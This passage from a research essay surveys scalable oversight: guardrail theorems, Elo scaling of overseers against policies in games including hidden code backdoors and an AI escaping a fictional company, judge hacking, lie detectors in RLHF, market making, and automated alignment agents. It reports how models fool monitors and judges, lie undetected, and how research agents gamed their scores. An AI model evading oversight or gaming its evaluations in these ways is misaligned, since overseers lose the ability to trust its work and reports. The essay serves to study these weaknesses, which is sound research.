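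A real Predictor would therefore only approximate the correct probabilities. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on safety methods that improve with more compute, asks whether the approximation provably converges and how quickly it gets better. Bengio and colleagues (2026) claim accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computation. They propose using safety margins and withholding answers until then. A margin has to be at least as large as the Predictor's error. If the Predictor's estimates can be off by one percentage point, they can't show that an action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

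### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

The 2026 paper also considers Predictors that are still imperfect. It calls a Predictor dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

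Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the probability is this small almost entirely because the example does. If one Predictor in a thousand consistently failed to recognize gradual manipulation, that one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be about one in a thousand.

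Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, which removes one important source of coordinated errors. But training also makes networks treat similar questions alike, so a mistake about one manipulative message is likely to recur with the next one, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the argument by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

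The theorem also measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that allows it can still count as safe. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### What LawZero has tested

LawZero's published work on Scientist AI up to late 2026 is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper states what the program that labels the data must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm. It doesn't measure how well the labeling works or whether the Predictor is suitably cautious, and leaves both to future work. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

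LawZero's list of its research includes no trained Scientist AI. The experiment it describes used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence of a text, then asked the model to identify the sentence. The models could do this, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to recognize that it is in training. The result is relevant to evaluation awareness, but the experiment doesn't test the Predictor.

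Tests of individual parts are at an early stage. MATS's *LawZero*, a description of research projects for trainees, proposes testing whether language models generalize better when their training texts state the source of each claim. It also proposes developing faster ways to estimate a predictor's uncertainty, which the guardrail would need to set its safety margins.

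## Whether stronger models help the overseer or the system overseen

Stronger models make oversight easier only if they help the overseer more than the system overseen. They write sharper critiques, find more proofs and judge more accurately, but the same progress makes the overseen model better at misleading whoever checks it. A guardrail that catches one agent's harmful plans may therefore miss those of a more capable successor.

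### Two slopes

We can treat overseer and policy as opponents in a game and give them Elo ratings, as chess federations do with players. If the overseer's rating is G and the policy's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the overseer starts 200 points ahead and gains 50 points a year, while each new policy gains 100:

| Year | Overseer's rating | Policy's rating | Overseer beats the current policy | Overseer beats the original policy |
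|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 50% | 91% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 24% | 97% |

A developer who kept testing overseers on the original policy would see steady improvement, while oversight of the current policy got worse every year.

Stronger models help a human overseer very little, because people don't become more capable with each model release. Better tools can help, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no known research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

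### Measuring the slopes in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had up to 14 language models play each game as both the overseer and the system overseen. Each model received a separate rating for each role, based on how often it won. The researchers measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then measured a slope for each role, which is the number of points the role's rating gains for each point of general rating.

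| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's slope | Policy's slope | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer among them | Steeper | Rising | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Rising | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden malfunction in a program | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
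| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rising | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

The last column shows results assuming the policy's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, a gap at which voters would prefer the policy's answers about ten times out of eleven. Debate has the best result, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. A favorable slope therefore isn't enough if the overseer starts too far behind.

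In Backdoor Code, the policy had to write a program that passed its original tests, failed on a chosen input and escaped the reviewer's notice. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but those that worked were no harder to detect. Their advantage should shrink once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor.

The models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, so the success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Within the tested range, even the strongest policies beat the weakest code reviewers barely half the time. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. In Wargames, the policy only described its escape, and another model judged whether it had succeeded.

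They expect the lines to flatten eventually. In a simple counting game, greater general ability stopped helping once the strongest models found the perfect strategy. A smarter opponent has no advantage over an overseer that already plays perfectly. This applies to a bug-free proof checker but not to a judge of safety reports.

### Overseeing in several steps

Developers could also cover a large gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step succeeds. If ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general rating, the chance over n steps is

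P = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

D is the total gap in general rating, and A is the overseer's advantage over a policy of equal general ability. With D = 800 and A = 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25% and four steps 33%. Ten steps succeed only 23% of the time, because each step adds another chance of failure. If the overseer has no advantage (A = 0), a single step is best. Splitting a 400-point gap into two steps, for example, lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

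The success rates in the table already use the best number of steps for each game. They assume that the steps are independent and that any model that passes its check becomes a trustworthy overseer. But a model that deceived its overseer could help the next model do the same. Developers would also have to repeat the process. If each round has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half after seven rounds.

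### Better judges and shared mistakes

The rating model makes success depend only on the difference between the two sides. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the judge's own quality matters more. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics, with model judges as the only source of reward. The table shows how many wrong answers the judges accepted from a policy with 0.5 billion parameters:

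| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's debate experiment, where the weakened judge was quickly exploited. Across families, size predicted resistance poorly. In one comparison, a policy facing a judge five times its size took 3.5 times as long to fool it as a smaller policy took to fool a judge six times its size, which suggests that the size gap between judge and policy isn't the only factor. Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 combinations of judge and policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about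 judges that are weaker than the policies they evaluate.

A stronger judge may also make more of the same mistakes as the model it oversees. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine model judges favored models whose answers resembled their own, after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

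Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This can cancel out gains in accuracy. If a policy and its overseer each get 20% of questions wrong independently, both are wrong on 4%, and the policy's mistakes on those questions go unnoticed. If they improve until each gets 10% wrong but share half of those mistakes, the unnoticed mistakes rise to 5% of questions.

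### Lie detectors that grow with the model

Another approach builds the overseer from the internals of the model it oversees. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposes training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using a small set of answers labeled truthful or deceptive. When developers collect preferences for RLHF, a reliable but expensive reviewer scores the answers this lie detector flags, and a cheap reviewer scores the rest. The incentive to lie remains, because the cheap reviewer may prefer a lie that the detector misses.

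*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models could have made it work better or worse. They separate truth from lies more clearly in their activations, which helps the detector. But larger reward models learn the cheap reviewer's weaknesses more accurately, and more capable policies may exploit those weaknesses better. The simulated reviewer had about a 73% chance of choosing an undetected lie over the truth.

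When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected after training, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was weaker when the detector caught fewer lies. For Qwen models, it was not statistically significant at catch rates of 70% or below.

This result is encouraging because the detector reads the activations of the model that developers are about to train, so it doesn't have to come from a weaker model. But the detector is only part of the reason for the result. At catch rates of 80% or below, larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, which offset this effect. A large model that started out more deceptive might not follow the same trend.

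The detector also needs training examples that resemble the answers it will check. At a catch rate of 90%, a detector trained on such examples wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Sending that many honest answers to expensive reviewers would eliminate most of the savings.

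Developers can avoid the expensive reviewers by rejecting every flagged answer, which worked about as well in these experiments. People would then only have to label the detector's training examples, which would ease the limit on human input. But all the lies could be recognized from information in the conversation, so the experiments didn't test lies about things only the model knew. Even in the best case, about one answer in seven was an undetected lie.

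### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can get reliable answers from a model they can't fully trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

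Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and a model is right 60% of the time, independently of what the person knows. If the person defers to the model on the other questions, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% right. This is better than the model alone, even though the person catches none of its errors on questions they can't answer. If a later model is right 90% of the time, including on every question the person can answer, the two together are still right 90% of the time.

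On general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer. People did best when they sent no messages. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which people could rarely answer themselves because they had too little time to read the stories.

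Recchia and colleagues also had 106 people check GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, people were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had suggested what to look up. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, often because they found nothing that contradicted those answers.

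Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for checking its wrong answers would help a non-expert, so a newer model might be more useful. But the experiment shows why studies should compare oversight methods with simply deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a frontier model that simply argued for its own answer.

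### The case for high-compute alignment

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One response is to scale up oversight along with training. Stephen McAleer argued for this in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk that Noam Brown gave on his behalf (Brown, 2025). Developers used to put most of their compute into pre-training and then align the model with a little RLHF. McAleer argued that this is inadequate for agents that learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning. Such an agent might recognize the alignment exercises and behave well only during them, and it would eventually outsmart small, trusted monitors.

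McAleer therefore wanted alignment to be part of the main reinforcement learning run, using methods that improve with more compute. One method trains a grader against an opponent that keeps searching for ways to fool it. Each successful attempt becomes a new training example, so more compute should produce a more robust grader. Developers would use the grader during training and to monitor the finished agent. For tasks without known answers, he suggested using debate and other forms of scalable oversight within the same run.

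Using as much compute for oversight as for the rest of training would delay a developer by about five months. If the amount used for oversight stayed fixed, however, it would soon become negligible compared with training. An amount equal to 10% of training compute today would equal only 0.4% in two years if training compute grew fivefold a year.

Brown agreed that alignment methods must scale but disagreed with two of McAleer's claims. He thought more reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking rather than creating a fundamentally different one. He also thought weaker models might be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is an easier task. Engels and colleagues' experiment gives this second point some support, since even the weakest code reviewers did well against the strongest policies. But more capable reviewers performed only slightly better than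 weaker ones, so that advantage may not last.

Training the grader also requires a reliable way to tell whether the opponent has fooled it, which fuzzy tasks don't offer. Brown pointed out that developers would have to hope that a grader trained on checkable tasks stays robust on fuzzy ones. More compute lets the opponent try more ways to fool the grader, but it doesn't provide the correct answers for fuzzy tasks.

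## How to decide which proposals to revisit

Researchers can rule out many old proposals before running an experiment. It makes sense to start with checks that need only reading and arithmetic, then use compute to test the proposals that pass.

### The original objection and the growth of cost

People often remember only that a proposal was "impractical", so researchers should check what its inventors and critics wrote. What would make the proposal practical depends on the limit behind their objections. Cheaper chips help if the objection was about compute, but not if it was that judges are easily fooled. In 2018, for example, amplification needed better language models, which is a capability limit, so the time to try it again is when models have improved. Obfuscated arguments were a conceptual limit on the original debate rules, so theorists were right to change the rules instead of waiting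 for better debaters.

The next step is to write down how much computation and how many human judgments the method needs, each as a function of the size of the task. For a method with a constant overhead, the waiting-time formula gives a rough date for trying again. If the requirements grow exponentially, researchers should look for a better algorithm, as Gross and colleagues did.

### Whether unlimited compute would make the method safe

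Some proposals would be unsafe with any amount of compute, and researchers can discover this with less effort by reasoning than by running an experiment. Jesse Hoogland turns this check into a principle in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025). The title refers to Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Hoogland concludes that solutions to AI safety should also get better with compute. For example, researchers can test safeguards by having one team of models attack them while another defends. The longer the game runs, the more reliably researchers can estimate how often a scheming model would succeed.

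But a method also has to approach something safe as compute increases. A reader of the essay pointed out that RLHF improves with compute too, since larger reward models are harder to exploit. With more compute, however, the reward model approaches a perfect imitation of the human evaluators, including their mistakes, so RLHF won't become a reliable way to oversee work that people can't judge.

Hoogland borrows a division of labor for studying these limits from Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper. Researchers use theory to work out what a method would do with enough compute and data, usually under simplifying assumptions. They use experiments to check whether those assumptions are reasonable and whether training has come close to the limit. Irving applies a similar split to debate and amplification, which he describes as shortcuts through a huge computation. The first question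 is whether the whole computation, and slightly changed versions of it, would be safe if someone ran every branch. The second is whether training produces a model that behaves like one of those versions. If people are systematically biased, the method may fail the first test, and then even successful training would not make it safe.

One commenter objected that Hoogland's principle restates what "scalable" already meant. The reply, which is correct, was that scalable oversight means extending human oversight to systems with more than human abilities, which isn't necessarily the same as turning compute into safety. A better training course for human judges could improve oversight without using any compute, and testing a chatbot on another billion ordinary questions uses a lot of compute without helping anyone judge superhuman work. Still, most of the methods in the essay were already meant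 to scale in both ways, so its main contribution is to make that unstated hope an explicit requirement that a proposal can fail.

Practical training must also be able to reach a proposal's safe limit. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, Hoogland and others launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory, notes that debate is useless if training can't reach its safe equilibria. Researchers need experiments to find out whether training can reach them.

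### Telling a weak model from a bad idea

A failed experiment is weak evidence against an idea if the models weren't capable enough to carry it out. Suppose researchers think a proposal has a 30% chance of being sound. With a weak model, a sound proposal fails the test 95% of the time and an unsound one 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the chance of soundness from 30% to only 29%. If a sound proposal would fail just 20% of the time with a more capable model, and an unsound one still 99% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 8%. Researchers who treat both failures alike will abandon good ideas, and the early null results on debate could easily have caused this.

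Weak experiments can also make a flawed idea look sound. Irving thinks most oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect the problem, which has discouraged others from studying it in detail.

One useful experiment replaces a component of the method with a perfect one to see whether that component caused the failures. In a question tree, researchers can supply the true answers to the subquestions. Suppose the tree was right 55% of the time with a model's subanswers. If true subanswers raise that to 95%, the model's subanswers were the problem, and better models should fix it. If accuracy rises only to 58%, the problem is how the tree splits questions or combines answers. For formal verification, researchers can supply a specification that experts have checked. If the model then writes correct programs and proves that they meet the specification,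 it had lacked a good specification rather than skill at proving.

In this design, a true subanswer can give away the final answer, so researchers should also give the same facts to a model that answers directly. If two components are broken, replacing either one alone may change nothing, so they should replace each separately and then both together. The design also works only on tasks that someone can already check, because the perfect component usually comes from an answer key.

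The other design runs the same method on several models of different strength and measures how the method's advantage over the baseline changes. This trend can be more informative than the result for any one model. For example, the recursive setup hurt an older Qwen model but helped a newer one, so someone who had tested only the older model would have dropped the method. However, two models from different generations differ in more than strength, so a convincing trend needs several models trained in similar ways.

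Researchers should also compare a method with the simplest alternative that uses as much compute. For an oversight method, the alternatives include letting the judge answer alone, deferring to the stronger model, and taking a majority vote of many direct answers. They should vary the strength of the overseer and the overseen system separately, because an oversight method can improve every year and still fall behind the systems it oversees.

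### Market making as a worked example

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) is a good candidate for this procedure because it includes a clear mechanism, theoretical claims and a call for experiments. It trains two models to work with a human judge. The market maker predicts how likely the judge is to answer yes to a question after reading the relevant arguments. The trader then writes an argument to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction. The market maker predicts again, and they repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Finally, the judge reads the arguments and gives a probability. Training rewards the market maker for predicting this probability at every step, and the trader for how far each argument moves the prediction.

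Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and the market maker first predicts 70%. The trader presents evidence of a missed inspection, and the prediction falls to 30%. Evidence of a later repair then raises it to 45%. No further argument changes it, and the judge also gives 45%. With enough training, the market maker should predict 45% immediately, because it has learned which arguments would come up. Developers then use the market maker without the trader. The idea comes from prediction markets, where a stable price suggests that no trader knows anything that would move it.

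The trader has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about the current step. A trader that planned ahead could use a misleading argument to push the bridge prediction from 70% to 90%, then reveal the missed inspection and bring it down to 30%. This moves the prediction by 80 points in total instead of 40.

Compute isn't the main obstacle to using debate. Ten rounds take about 20 model calls per training question, and after training, each answer takes one call. The judge gives one verdict per question, but has to read all the arguments first, which takes time.

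The method also looks powerful in theory, since an ideal market maker reaches EXP, as amplification does. In Hubinger's proof, from *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the judge accepts only arguments that cite the market maker's own predictions on related questions and add one step the judge can check.

The proof assumes that the market has settled at a point where the trader can't gain anything. In the comments on the proposal, a critic doubted that training would reach that point and gave an example. Many coins lie on a table, and the judge must estimate how many show heads. The trader and the market maker see all the coins, but the judge sees only those that the trader reveals, one per argument, and counts each of the others as half a head. If the trader reveals random coins, each one moves the judge's estimate by half a head, so the trader keeps earning reward. If the market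 maker learned to give the true total at once, the trader would earn nothing. The trader may therefore learn to stay unpredictable to the market maker.

Hubinger replied that a trader that behaves this way is considering how its habits affect the market maker, so it isn't myopic in the sense he meant. When the critic asked how to train a myopic trader, Hubinger answered that some ordinary training methods at least don't discourage myopia, but that guaranteeing it would require extra safeguards, and nobody knew whether those would work.

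Another objection is that market making can require far more steps than debate for long calculations. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. Debaters can repeatedly halve the list and settle the dispute in ten rounds. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer instead of picking the better of two arguments, which takes 1,023 additions. Hubinger proposed letting the trader cite the market maker's predictions for each half of the list. But the judge can't check those predictions, and early in training many will be wrong.

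The most serious objection to market making is that people may settle on a wrong answer. If a false argument is more convincing than every correction, the market converges on the answer it supports. One commenter imagined a first argument so manipulative that the judge never reads the rest. Hubinger accepted that market making shares debate's problem with convincing falsehoods, but he hoped that letting the trader question earlier versions of itself would expose lies. More compute would make the trader better at finding such arguments, so market making has a conceptual limit when judges can be manipulated this way.

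### What the market-making experiments measured

The first implementations skipped training. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), showed that open language models could play both roles. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, then prompted models from three families to do so on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The market maker gave up to ten judgments, and the exchange ended early if its last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other. Averaging the gains over the five sets of questions gives these results for the Qwen3 family:

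| Model size (parameters) | Average gain over the model's first answer (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.6 |
| 4 billion | 10.5 |
| 8 billion | 14.0 |
| 14 billion | 8.3 |
| 32 billion | 4.0 |
| 235 billion | 6.5 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that market making does nothing, while one who stopped at 8 billion parameters would have expected the gains to keep growing. Gho and colleagues suggest that the gains shrink because larger models start with fewer mistakes to correct. They could test this by measuring the share of mistakes that the method removes. A gain of five points removes a tenth of the mistakes if accuracy starts at 50%, but half of them if it starts at 90%. Fewer initial mistakes can't explain why two other models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, did slightly worse on average after trading.

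The baseline was also too easy to beat, because a full exchange takes up to 19 model calls and the first answer takes only one. Some of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from market making. Market making scored up to 8% higher than debate, though in some configurations debate improved more over its own starting point.

More importantly, the experiment had no weaker overseer. The same model played both trader and market maker, nobody instructed the trader to deceive, and the score was the accuracy of the model's own final judgment. The results suggest that some models benefit from arguing with themselves, but they provide little evidence on the objections, which concern whether training would make a market maker truthful.

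The easiest informative test to run now is probably the coin game. The critic who invented it considered writing a simulation, which would need only two small networks and a short program as the judge. If the market maker doesn't learn to report the true total even in this game, better language models are unlikely to help, because the game is already easy to understand and argue about.

If the market maker does learn, researchers could next try questions that depend on a known list of facts, replacing the trader with a program that always presents the most relevant fact. If the market maker still settled on wrong answers, that would suggest a fault in the judge or the stopping rule. Training both language models against a weaker judge would be worthwhile only after this test. Researchers should keep that judge fixed, use traders of several strengths, and count how often the market settles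 on a falsehood. If this happens more often with stronger traders, better models are improving persuasion more than judgment. Debate, with the same judge and the same number of model calls, would be a suitable baseline.

### How cheap retesting has become

AI agents can now run much of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

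PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers, so the measure already includes a perfect-component test. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, which is a PGR of 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares AI agents with human researchers on a task that involved predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and succeeded in many directions that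 the researchers had expected to fail. The comparison favors the agents somewhat, since the researchers only tuned existing methods, but a small research group could afford a retest at this price.

The best method transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and partly to code, with 0.47. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. They suspect the gain was small because they scored the model's preferences too crudely. But the agents also tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so success on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

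Failures may not carry over either. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed here, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues think they might work with more capable models. An automated search that scored every old proposal on a 4-billion-parameter model would repeat the mistake of testing proposals too early.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the entire project. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had only one score to protect and knew what an honest solution looked like.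 Cheating would be much harder to recognize in debate or market making on questions without an answer key.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, while proposals by human safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records.

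### Who should choose what to revisit

If automated researchers like these decided which proposals to revisit, they would probably keep improving popular methods and rarely pick up a neglected one from 2020. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste, and the directions that succeeded against expectations support this. But when the nine agents had no assigned starting points, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. In the follow-up, 98% of the proposals against sycophancy used the same published technique.

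The choice is also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues describe steering a body of research as a fuzzy task that people can't supervise well, because it requires judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Ordinary science corrects such misjudgments over time. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why this may not work for alignment, where the most direct test of an idea can be too dangerous to run. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) is more optimistic about the part of the field that resembles normal experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This supports letting agents run well-defined retests, but not letting them decide what the results imply for systems that don't exist yet.

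Others would put the effort into methods already in use, which developers can test on real models and which are improving fast. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But that gap covers only what benchmarks measure, and Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Resolution argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, with no explanation of when they will stop working. Resolution raises money for the alternatives, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about explanation is sound, because a good score on today's models doesn't show what will happen once models are more capable than their overseers.

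Revisiting old proposals is cheap, at least at the start. Ten retests at $18,000 each would cost less than 0.2% of the $108 million base grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Money is less scarce than people who can design a test that agents can't cheat on and that still measures the right thing. This favors keeping most effort on methods in use and having people select a few old proposals on paper before agents run the experiments.

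*Automation collapse* (Irving and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason to keep people involved in the design. If experiments are the only evidence that automated research is sound, a more constrained setup, in which people define more of the structure, may give the same assurance and be easier to analyze. Old proposals such as debate and market making have rules that people wrote and can reason about, which gives them an advantage over a method that an agent found by trial and error.

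Anyone who retests a proposal should publish failures too, naming the models used and the component that failed. Researchers usually report only what worked, whereas automated agents record every failed attempt by default. With that record, the next group could tell whether a proposal failed because of its design or because of a model that is now obsolete.
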